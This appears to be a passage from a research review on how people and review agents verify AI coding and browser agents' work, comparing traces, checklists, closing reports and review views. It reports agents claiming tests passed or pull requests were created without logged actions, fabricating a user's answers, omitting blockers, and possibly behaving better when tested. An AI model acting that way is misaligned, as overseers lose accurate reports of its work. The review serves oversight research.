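People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they accepted two right answers with the new interface that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. The interval for accuracy is so wide that the new interface could have helped a lot or done moderate harm, so "no meaningful effect" means that 12 people were too few to tell.

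The confidence scores are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer had a confidence score of 3.64, compared with 5.05 for people who rightly accepted one. A team could have used that gap to decide which runs to check again. With the new interface, the scores were nearly the same, at 4.82 for people who wrongly accepted an answer and 4.71 for those who rightly accepted one.

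This result is still tentative, because the interval only just excludes zero and is one of nine that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. If there were no real effects and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one interval excluding zero would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. There were also only 11 wrongly accepted answers with each interface, and some of them must have come from the same people.

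### Green marks for the agent's own mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had deliberately based the list on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green mark. The shop owner's agent reported that all tests passed, so "All tests pass" would also get a green mark. The owner would see the same false claim twice, and the mark would make it look as if it had been checked.

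This explanation is plausible but untested, because no participant saw the new interface without the marks. One participant complained that a check mark made the system seem "100% confident". Another accepted an answer after concluding that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense. The Flowchart had the same problem, but participants gave this kind of reason less often here than in the design comparison.

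People also tended to check the parts that had a clear answer. Nine checked calculations and four checked whether the screenshots matched the text, but they missed mistakes elsewhere. Checking the calculations wouldn't have caught the estimated aquarium price, because the agent's arithmetic was correct.

A larger experiment with a coding agent found that people who missed errors were similarly confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used the agent to write Python functions. In some tasks the agent's code passed the checks provided but had a defect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and people who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident.

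Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether people had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. The experiment shows that people can be very confident in faulty code when the available checks pass, even after a warning about those checks. It didn't compare displays, so it can't show that green marks cause false confidence.

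Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, people are unlikely to stay alert for the one wrong mark on a display that is green nearly every time.

### What the studies could not test

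Many participants in the final study did the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, since someone who finds the answer independently hardly needs either. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Someone who only glances at the list might benefit more from the assumptions than these participants did, or be misled more by a wrong check mark.

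The studies may also understate how useful the assumptions are. Every question in the final study had a single answer the researchers counted as right, but three participants disagreed with assumptions behind the answers and would have changed them for their own purposes. Half of the participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in daily work than in the study. In the aquarium task, for example, the answer a family needs depends on whether it is from Seattle or Oregon, which only the family knows.

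A list of requirements, like the citations in a research report, can't show whether the search was complete. Every participant in the final study thought the agent hadn't been thorough on at least one task.

The participants all worked for one company and already knew about agents, and all three studies used the same browser agent. Other users might find the final interface harder, since half of these experienced participants said it took a lot of learning. The links do seem to have worked, since all 12 participants used the text trace, compared with half of those in the design comparison.

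### Who writes the list?

The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. In a real product, software would have to write them, and its mistakes would appear in the display. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* describes new chat and browser views, based on user studies, for Magentic-UI's successor, but mentions no list of requirements and assumptions.

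Software has become fairly good at checking requirements. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for browser agents that writes its criteria from the request alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's statements. This could have caught the pizza order with two items instead of three. The checker passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two earlier checkers passed at least 22% and at least 45%.

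The criteria can be wrong. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add requirements that the user never stated, and they had to design against this. A user who sees a red cross beside such a requirement would waste time on it and might take the next red cross less seriously.

Assumptions are harder to list because the agent may never mention them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The models had to identify that decision from the earlier steps. They scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1, and between 0.28 and 0.52 when Sun and colleagues first organised the trace into groups of related evidence.

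At that level, an automatic list for the shop owner might include the date format and leave out UTC. Two participants in the final Magentic-UI study suspected that details were missing when they saw few or no assumptions. Others could easily take a short list to mean that the agent had assumed very little.

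## What an agent's closing report leaves out: 5,851 coding sessions compared with their logs

Most products show the agent's closing report in full, and many developers rely on such summaries instead of reading the steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Much of this gap between reports and logs comes from how they counted, but the few claims they checked by hand are more worrying.

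### Plan, log and report

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who installed the session-saving tool Entire and agreed to make their logs public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) warns that these early adopters may not be typical users. Claude Code produced 82.9% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so their results are mostly about one product. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions.

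They compared three records from each session: the plan, which is what the agent said it would do in its messages or in a task list, the log of tool calls, and the closing report. Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so they converted all three into sequences of six action types:

- READ: opening files or searching
- WRITE: creating or editing files
- EXECUTE: running commands, tests or builds
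- NETWORK: fetching something from another machine
- ORCHESTRATE: managing task lists and subagents
- OTHER

The shop owner's 12 calls would become six READs, three WRITEs and three EXECUTEs.

A language model split the closing reports into 20,641 claims. About 63% described an action, such as editing a file, and 32% an outcome, such as "all tests pass". The remaining 5% were about something the agent had not done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or command, simple rules picked the first log entry that contained the name. Another model handled the claims the rules couldn't match.

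### Why nine tenths of the log is missing

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log).

The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions must omit at least 93.2% of them (1 − 4/59). The measured median omission was 94.9%, equivalent to three matched actions in a 59-action session. The mean was lower, at 90.6%, because some reports covered a larger share of a short log. The "one in eleven" figure comes from this mean, which leaves 9.4% of actions mentioned.

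Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. But their comparison also widens the gap between report and log in a way they don't discuss. They compared only the last message of each session with the log of the whole session, in which the developer may have made many requests. For an earlier release of about the same size, the abstract of *SWE-chat* gives more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or roughly ten prompts per session and six tool calls per prompt.

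If the last request in a 59-action session took six calls and the closing report mentioned four of them, the report left out a third of the work on that request. Its omission score would still be 93%, because the score counts every action in the session. The developer had probably read messages about the earlier work when the agent finished it. Those messages can add a lot of information. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding the earlier reports to the latest one more than doubled the share of questions a model could answer.

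The other measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could rebuild. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the closing report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed actions that match the log) and recall (the share of logged actions that the list includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

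An F1 of 1 means a perfect list. The mean was 0.20 and the median 0.14. Length has a large effect on this score too. If the model lists four actions, all correct, precision is 100% but recall is only 4/59, or 6.8%, so F1 is 0.13. The typical score is therefore close to what a short, accurate report would get. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.20 means recovering about 11% of the log, not the fifth that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe.

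A high score wouldn't make a report useful for checking, either. The line "Read 4 files, ran 2 searches, made 3 edits, ran 3 commands" lists every type of action in the shop owner's run, so a reader could score a perfect 1, but it shows none of the three faults.

Omission has the same weakness. The agent's report, "Fixed the date parsing in the importer. All tests pass", can match an edit and a test run, which leaves out 83% of the 12 calls. A better report might be:

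```
Fixed the date parsing. I took the month-first format from
backup/import.yaml, ran 4 of 212 tests (all 4 passed) and
treated the timestamps as UTC.
```

This reveals all three faults but matches only one more call, the read of the settings file, so it still leaves out 75%. The UTC assumption doesn't count because the agent made no tool call for it.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether agents report what they planned instead of what they did. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone.

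Developers were no more likely to modify or remove code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. But someone who judges a run by its plan, as some of the interviewed developers did, may be approving steps the agent never took.

To measure the drift, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of action types in the three records. Suppose an agent plans to read the importer, edit it and run the tests:

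| Record | Action types |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE |
| Report: "Updated the importer. All tests pass." | WRITE, EXECUTE |

Both steps implied by the report appear in the plan in the same order, so the plan scores 1. Only one of them appears in the log, so the log scores 0.5. The drift score is the difference, 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

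Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero and only 38.7% were positive, so reports didn't generally follow the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the largest departures, reports mostly resembled the abandoned plan.

Part of this pattern follows from how the drift score is calculated. The score can be positive only when the agent skips or reorders a planned step, because if it completes every step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found nearly the same effect after allowing for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove the score's dependence on skipped or reordered steps.

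A simple test would be to pair each plan and log with a closing report from another session. If the score still rose as much, the measure itself would be producing the drift. It is plausible that agents describe abandoned plans as finished work, but without such a test this study doesn't establish it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also stress that the result doesn't show intent or prove that the reported outcomes are false.

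### "All tests pass" without a test run

For each hand-checked claim, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked in the session's log for an action that supported it, so the checks don't depend on these scores.

| Claim | What the log contained | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reads and text searches of test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File edits and git status checks, but no push | No |
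| "Created PR #117." | Calls inspecting an automatic check, but none creating a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | The command that posts the comment | Yes |

The first claim is worse than the one in the shop owner's case, where the agent ran four tests. Here the agent searched the test files for text but never ran a test. The log covers the whole session, so an earlier request can't explain the missing test run.

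An unsupported claim can still be true. The tests might have passed if someone had run them, and someone else might have created the pull request. In other cases, agents reported numbers, such as 39 modified files, when the log contained only a handful of writes. That is suspicious, but the number could still be right because a single command like an automatic formatter can change dozens of files.

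Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich assessed every claim to find out how common unsupported ones were. They used rules for 45.2% of the verdicts and a model judge for most of the others. In total, 35.3% of claims were rated unsupported. To check the model, the researchers hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
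| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. That is a poor result, because they would have agreed on about 45% by chance, given how often each of them answered "supported". Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.19.

For this reason, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, as 37 of the 66 claims it accepted failed the hand check. The researchers therefore consider 35.3% a minimum, which is probably right, though the model also wrongly rejected seven claims. The hand check can't give a better overall rate, because they chose the 99 claims to cover each type of verdict rather than at random.

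### Do agents leave out what matters?

A closing report should include the facts that would change what the reader does next. To stay short, it has to leave out most steps, and readers don't need a list of every file search.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich come closest to testing this when they compare omission with later corrections. In sessions where developers later modified or removed the agent's lines, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher, after allowing for factors such as the number of actions and claims. They rightly call this difference small, as it amounts to about one action in a session of 59. But that action could be a routine search or the failed command that explains why the work is wrong, and the measure gives both the same weight.

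Later changes are also a rough sign of error. In the larger release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that people deleted 29.8% of the code agents had written before they committed the work. Some of that code was probably fine but unwanted. Errors that nobody notices also go uncorrected. The shop owner's missing time-zone conversion could stay in the importer for months while the session counted as uncorrected.

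Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 commands in the logs that are hard or impossible to undo, such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, which can overwrite colleagues' work. A developer would want to know about nearly all of these. The share that agents mentioned in their closing reports would therefore be a more direct test than the average over all 355,942 actions, but the paper doesn't give it.

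There is more evidence on false statements than on omissions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent would say part of an interface was finished, and the developer would reply that it still didn't work.

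That percentage refers to episodes, not sessions. It works out to about 3,640 misreports, so at most 18% of sessions contained one that the developer visibly objected to, and fewer if some sessions had several. Misreports that nobody noticed don't appear in the data. The study also isn't independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, because 5,785 of its sessions come from SWE-chat.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but Tang and colleagues found no significant rise in editor or terminal sessions considered separately. Terminal sessions became more common and had a higher share of misreports (26.7%, versus 20.4% in editors), which may explain part of the overall rise.

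Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a model judge to check agents' claims against the transcripts, rather than relying on developers to notice overselling. Overselling includes claiming a check that never took place. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. It counted as severe only if the behaviour was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live.

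One agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken. All 16 questions came back unanswered, but the agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user was confused because they had never been asked anything. A report of "all tests pass" after a partial test run would often fall below this threshold, so the 1.8% figure is weak evidence of how often routine reports are wrong.

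OpenAI has found that some agents also leave out things that went wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026, behaved about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "Blocker Deception".

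A missing file is one of the most useful things an agent can report. If the shop owner's agent had failed to open `config/import.yaml` and then used the backup copy, the owner could have learned from one sentence about the failure where the wrong date format came from. In a 59-action session, leaving out that failure would raise omission by less than two percentage points.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, so changing the harness alone can make a closing report more honest. A company that runs the same models in its own harness would have to write similar instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If the model reports more carefully during tests, it may leave out more obstacles in everyday work.

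### Linking claims to checks

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that products treat claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. If an agent reports that it edited a file, the interface can link to the edit. If it reports that all tests pass, the interface should link to the action that verified this, or mark the claim if there was no such action.

The extra line would take up little space. The reports contained about 1.2 outcome claims each, so most would need only one or two links. For the shop owner, it could look like this:

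```
All tests pass.
    Last test run: pytest -k parse_date
    4 passed, 208 deselected
```

The link must include the test result. A label such as "Verified by pytest" would establish only that pytest ran, and it would mislead the owner as the green check marks did in the final Magentic-UI study. The interface should also mark any edits made after that test run.

Agents can also write such reports themselves. In an example from Transluce, the test program printed that 256 tests had passed and 8 had been deselected. The agent reported, "All 256 tests pass, 8 integration tests deselected as expected." This is hardly longer than "All tests pass", and the user can see what the agent didn't test.

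The hard part is deciding which action verifies which claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model judge did badly at a very similar task, too often accepting the agent's claims. A stronger model might do better, but a wrong link could make a false claim look more trustworthy than it would with no link.

Simple rules are safer for claims about tests, builds and pushes, because these usually involve commands that software can recognise. The rules would still miss some checks, such as tests that a project runs through its own script or on another machine, so "No test run found in this session" would be a better label than "False". No command could prove a claim like "The code is now easier to read". If a product marked every such claim as unverified, people would soon learn to ignore the label.

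Links also can't reveal things the agent never mentions. The shop owner's report contains no claim about the settings file or UTC, so there would be nothing to link. To reveal those faults, a product has to start from the log instead of the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest highlighting the steps the agent took without planning them. In their data, that was 87% of the steps, so most of the log would be highlighted.

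A list of failed calls would be shorter, and the harness could produce it without relying on the agent's account. It would need some filtering, because failures are a normal part of programming: developers often run a test they expect to fail before they fix the code. The failures worth showing are those the agent never resolved, such as when it couldn't open a settings file and didn't try again.

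## Code review with and without the agent's trace

A product could also give the log to a second agent, which reads faster than a person and can test anything doubtful. In the cattrs example from Luo and colleagues, a reviewer caught a wrong assumption this way. To measure how often a trace helps, the researchers had review agents examine the same code with different views of the trace. The full trace helped only a little. Shorter or better organised views helped more, and the agent's messages alone worked almost as well as a method that used several times as many tokens.

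### 882 problems to look for

The code came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks made by the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes the tasks as newly written for 91 active open-source projects. A hand-written test program, the verifier, grades each solution by what the code does, regardless of its design. Three coding agents did every task: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the terminal version of GitHub Copilot. This produced 339 implementations, each with its trace.

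To score a review, Luo and colleagues needed a list of the problems in each implementation. Public projects with agent logs had few human review comments, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write the lists. The model compared the agent's patch with the task description and Datacurve's own solution, and wrote a comment on each problem it found. This produced 882 reference comments.

They tested the procedure on 100 pull requests by human programmers, each with an initial and a revised version. By comparing the two versions, GPT-5.5 reproduced an average of 81% of the 126 comments that human reviewers had made. This was probably easier, because programmers often revise a pull request in response to those comments, whereas Datacurve's solution isn't a revision of the agent's code. A difference between the solution and the agent's code may be a bug or just another way of doing the task. According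 to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026), the solution is provided for reviewers, and separate tests are used for grading. Only 51 of the 882 comments explained why an implementation had failed those tests.

The main measure is recall, the share of reference comments that the review matched. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the matches. Two comments matched if fixing the problem in one would resolve, or largely resolve, the problem in the other. The same model was the reviewer, running in both Codex and Copilot. The overall recall is the average across the six combinations of three sets of code and two review programs.

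### Messages, questions and the full trace

Every reviewer could see the diff and inspect the project's other files. "Diff only" therefore means without the trace, not without the surrounding code. The other reviewers got one of these:

- Full trace: the whole record, with no advice on which parts to read.
- Messages: the user's request and everything the agent wrote, including its closing report, but no tool calls or results.
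- Self-selected evidence: the whole record, with instructions to pick out useful evidence before looking at the code.
- Code first: the whole record, but only after the reviewer had assessed the code. It then searched the trace for claims to challenge.
- Evidence-linked map: the whole record, which the reviewer first turned into a list of questions. Each important question cited the steps behind it and named a place in the code, an example that might break it, and a test. The reviewer could run up to ten such tests, and it also made a separate pass through the code.

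| View | Recall, all problems | Recall, problems that explained a failed task | Median time per review | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% | 1.9–2.4 min | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trace | 25.9% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Code first | 27.1% | 32.5% | 2.6–4.1 min | $0.71–1.06 |
| Self-selected evidence | 27.8% | 31.7% | 2.2–3.4 min | $0.60–0.91 |
| Messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | 1.9–2.9 min | $0.45–0.60 |
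| Evidence-linked map | 30.4% | 40.4% | 3.2–7.1 min | $1.13–2.06 |

(The ranges cover the six combinations.)

The full trace contained everything in the other views, yet it gave the smallest gain. Luo and colleagues found that the reviewers had seen only about 10% of its text. Reviewers with self-selected evidence also had the full trace, but they were told to look for evidence first, and this instruction raised recall by 2 points. The messages view removed the tool output, so reviewers had much less text to skip.

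On code by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall was slightly lower with the full trace than with the diff, by 1.1 points in Codex and 0.5 in Copilot. That code had only 185 reference comments, so the drops amount to two comments in Codex and one in Copilot, too few to be evidence that the trace did harm.

Reviewers with the map had the highest recall but used 2.8 to 6.2 times as many input tokens as reviewers with only the diff. Across 678 reviews, reviewers with the messages matched 117 more reference comments than reviewers with only the diff. Based on median costs, this added about 7 cents per review, or roughly 40 cents per additional match. Reviewers with the map matched another 29 comments, for about $1.06 more per review than reviewers with the messages, or roughly $25 per additional match.

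Paying $25 to find a bug that breaks the task is still cheap, and the map did best on those bugs. But there were only 51 of them across three sets of code, so a few comments could change the result considerably. Luo and colleagues repeated the reviews three times only for GPT-5.5's code in Copilot, where the map and the messages tied at 36.7%, against 27.1% for the diff.

Messages did well here, but in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, an agent's messages added little and evidence from tool results helped much more. The model in that experiment had to answer from the text alone. A review agent can run the tests itself, so it needs the recorded output less and needs a hint about where to look more. Someone who approves a pull request without running anything is closer to the model in the experiment.

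### From a repaired test to a new bug

One map led to a bug in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. Developers group a service's addresses into routers, which can contain other routers. The coding agent had to add settings for automatic replies to certain requests, including OPTIONS requests, which a program sends to find out what it may do at an address. A developer can turn the OPTIONS setting on or off, or leave it unset. If an inner router's setting is unset, the outer router's should apply.

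During the run, one of the agent's own tests failed. An OPTIONS request returned 405 ("Method Not Allowed") instead of 200 (success) because the wrong setting took precedence. The agent fixed the precedence rule, and all 11 tests in its targeted set then passed.

When the reviewer built its map from this trace, it recorded the repair and asked whether the new rule still worked for nested or reused routers. It pointed to `include_router`, the function that copies one router's addresses into another, and proposed a test in which two outer routers with opposite settings include the same inner router.

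The reviewer ran a simpler version. It put an inner router into a middle one, with OPTIONS unset on both, and then put the middle router into an outer one with OPTIONS switched on. The request should have succeeded, but it returned 405. The diff explains why:

| Action | OPTIONS setting supplied | OPTIONS setting stored with the address |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the inner router into the middle one | Unset | Off, because the code falls back on `default=False` |
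| Copy the middle router into the outer one | On | Off, because the stored setting takes priority |

After the first copy, the code can't tell a setting that nobody chose from one that somebody switched off.

A careful reviewer could have found this bug without the trace, since `default=False` is in the diff. But the trace showed that the agent had already got precedence wrong once and repaired the failure, which gave the reviewer a reason to test precedence. A shorter display that listed only unresolved failures would have omitted this one.

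### The request that diff-only reviewers never saw

The diff-only reviewers were at a disadvantage unrelated to the agent's work because they didn't have the task description. All the other reviewers had it, since the user's request is part of the trace, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol when it wrote the reference comments. If a user asks for three settings and the agent adds two, the diff can look complete to a reviewer who doesn't know about the third.

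Luo and colleagues didn't test a view with the diff and the task description but no trace, so their study can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the task description. They examined the 4,928 questions in the maps and found that 98.7% cited something in the trace other than the request, so the questions did more than restate the requirements. But a question can cite a test run even if its main idea came from the request, so this doesn't show how many bugs the reviewers would have missed without the trace.

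Comparisons between views that included the request are more reliable. The messages beat the full trace by 3.2 points, and the request can't explain that difference because both views included it. The request could explain most or all of the 2.8-point difference between the diff and the full trace, since the diff was shown without it.

In other experiments, reviewers didn't clearly benefit from seeing the request. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, counting a comment as correct if it identified a planted error. Reviewers in a new session scored 28.6% when given only the work and 23.8% when also given the original request, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), withholding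 the request raised the scores of two weaker models by 2.2 and 3.0 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.2. However, many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can spot without knowing the request. Missing or misunderstood requirements are harder to spot without it, and DeepSWE's long tasks create many opportunities for such errors.

Reviewers who had the map also did more work. They could run ten targeted tests, delegate checks to helper agents and go through the code separately, so a diff-only reviewer with the same budget and a similar procedure might have closed part of the gap. Extra work is less likely to explain the gain from the messages, because those reviews took about as long and cost about as much as diff-only reviews. The most reliable result is therefore that the request and the agent's messages together added about 6 points for little extra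 time or money, though how much each contributed is unknown.

### Should a reviewer see the agent's reasons?

The usual argument for leaving out the trace is that reviewers should judge the code independently of the agent. An agent's messages are full of confident reasons for what it did, and a reviewer who reads them may come to share its mistakes. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found this in models that judged from a trace, without running the code, whether an agent had solved its task. The models relied heavily on the agent's stated thoughts and less on the patch, and the thoughts could mislead them. More generally, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that all eight models it tested judged identical code differently depending on its supposed author, the wording of the task or an earlier verdict.

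Luo and colleagues' code-first method should protect against this, since the reviewer forms its own view before reading the agent's. Yet it found fewer problems than the messages or the map, which put the agent's account first. A likely reason is that these reviewers had to name a fault and could run the code, so they could test a claim like "custom hooks will still work." The models in *R2E-Gym* only had to answer yes or no, which made such a claim a reason to say yes.

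Song also argued, on weak evidence, that a reviewer does better outside the conversation that produced the work. After Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified, reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session.

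*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) provides stronger evidence for giving the reviewer less. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests, and Kumar compared their comments with those of human reviewers. All eight scored lower when given extra information about the surrounding code and tests than when given just the diff and a short summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra information added only about 500 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

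*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the opposite result. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run code than when it had only the diff. The two results are compatible if context helps a reviewer that can look up what it needs but distracts one that must work from a fixed text. However, Kumar tested added code rather than traces, and used older models than Luo and colleagues' reviewer.

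The diff-only reviews also caught problems that the map missed. Counting each reference comment once for each review program, the results were:

| Found by | Reference comments |
|---|---|
| Both reviews | 288 |
| The map only | 286 |
| The diff only | 140 |
| Neither | 1,050 |

Running both reviews would have found 40% of the problems, compared with 33% for the map alone. Part of that gain is luck, because two reviews of the same kind also find different problems. In Song's second experiment, separate reviews by one model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. The map and diff reviews shared 30% to 45%, so changing the view may add a little more variety than repeating a review. A diff-only review costs around 50 cents or less, which is cheap enough to run alongside one that uses the trace. It is a poor replacement for a review with the trace, because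 including the messages costs only a few cents more.

### When the reviewer gets a folded trace

Review agents, like people looking at collapsed rows, may not see every step. A harness may have replaced early steps with a summary, or a subagent may have passed on only its result. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested this on finished runs from four collections. Seven models judged each run in full and again with some steps hidden. The question depended on the collection, for example whether a particular step was correct, whether the agent had acted safely or which of two runs was better.

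When Sheshanarayana and Goli folded several steps into one larger action, 31.0% of correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. Hiding steps behind a subagent had almost the same effect (30.9%), and cutting the early history had a smaller one (20.3%). Restoring the hidden steps brought back 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

These figures overstate the damage somewhat, because models don't always give the same verdict twice. In a smaller test with two models and two of the collections, Sheshanarayana and Goli asked again about the verdicts that had been lost. Some came back even though the model saw nothing new:

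| What the model received when asked again | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same view, with steps still hidden | 23–33% |
| The names of the hidden actions and tools, in order | 34–54% |
| The hidden steps in full | 74–83% |

Rows such as "Read file" and "Ran command", without paths or output, show a user roughly what the tool names alone would. The names helped, but the calls' arguments and results helped far more, much as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

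Some of the lost verdicts were cases where the model gave no usable verdict, which is often the right response when steps are hidden. Models that answered directly almost never declined to answer, and they gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases after folding. When instructed to check first whether they had enough evidence, they gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and no usable verdict in another 24.0%.

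### False alarms

Recall is a seriously incomplete measure, because a reviewer that complained about every line would score 100% and be useless. Luo and colleagues don't report precision, because a comment that matches no reference may still be correct. The similar comment counts are some reassurance that reviewers with the better views didn't find more problems simply by commenting more. Over all 678 reviews, there were 1,945 comments with the diff only, 1,890 with the messages and 1,994 with the map, or about three per review in each case.

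That doesn't show how many of the comments were wrong. Elaborate instructions can make a model too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code when they had to give a verdict, justify it, and propose a fix. The map might have a similar effect because it directs a reviewer to look for counterexamples, although running the proposed test should eliminate some false alarms.

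At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accept lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They estimate the value of a comment as

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × harm of a false alarm.

This resembles the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, but it also counts the harm of misleading the reader. Developers ignore or reject many review comments. OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from its automated reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that users of CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent, accepted 36.4% of its comments. Some of the other comments were probably correct but unimportant or outside the scope of the change.

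A review that finds no problems is weak evidence that the code has none. Even with the map, the reviewers missed about seven in ten of the reference problems. They may also have missed problems that aren't on the reference list, because GPT-5.6 Sol both did the reviews and wrote most of the list. A fault it doesn't recognise would be absent from both. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

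All of these reviewers were models, so any lesson for people is an inference. A person may need half an hour to read the messages from a long run, which a model may read in seconds. A short list of questions seems easier to adapt for people. The shop owner, for example, might be asked "The date format came from `backup/import.yaml`. Does `config/import.yaml` have the same one?" and could answer in a few seconds by opening a file.

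The checklist in the final Magentic-UI study didn't help people catch more wrong answers. But it marked requirements as met, whereas a question prompts people to check something. Luo and colleagues didn't test their map with people, so we don't know whether people would open the file.

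## Traces redrawn as graphs, trees and conversations: VibeTrace, AgentStepper and Atlas

Collapsed rows, checklists and lists of questions all show less of the trace. Three prototypes from 2026 instead rearrange the steps, so that a reader can find the right part of a run without starting at the top. VibeTrace draws a coding run as a graph, AgentStepper splits a run into two parallel conversations, and Atlas turns a long research run into a tree that includes options the agent didn't pursue.

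People answered questions about runs faster and more accurately with VibeTrace, and a few more participants found bugs when they used AgentStepper. But participants in these two studies didn't have to decide whether an agent's finished work was right, and the Atlas study measured only participants' opinions of the display.

### VibeTrace: a node for each action

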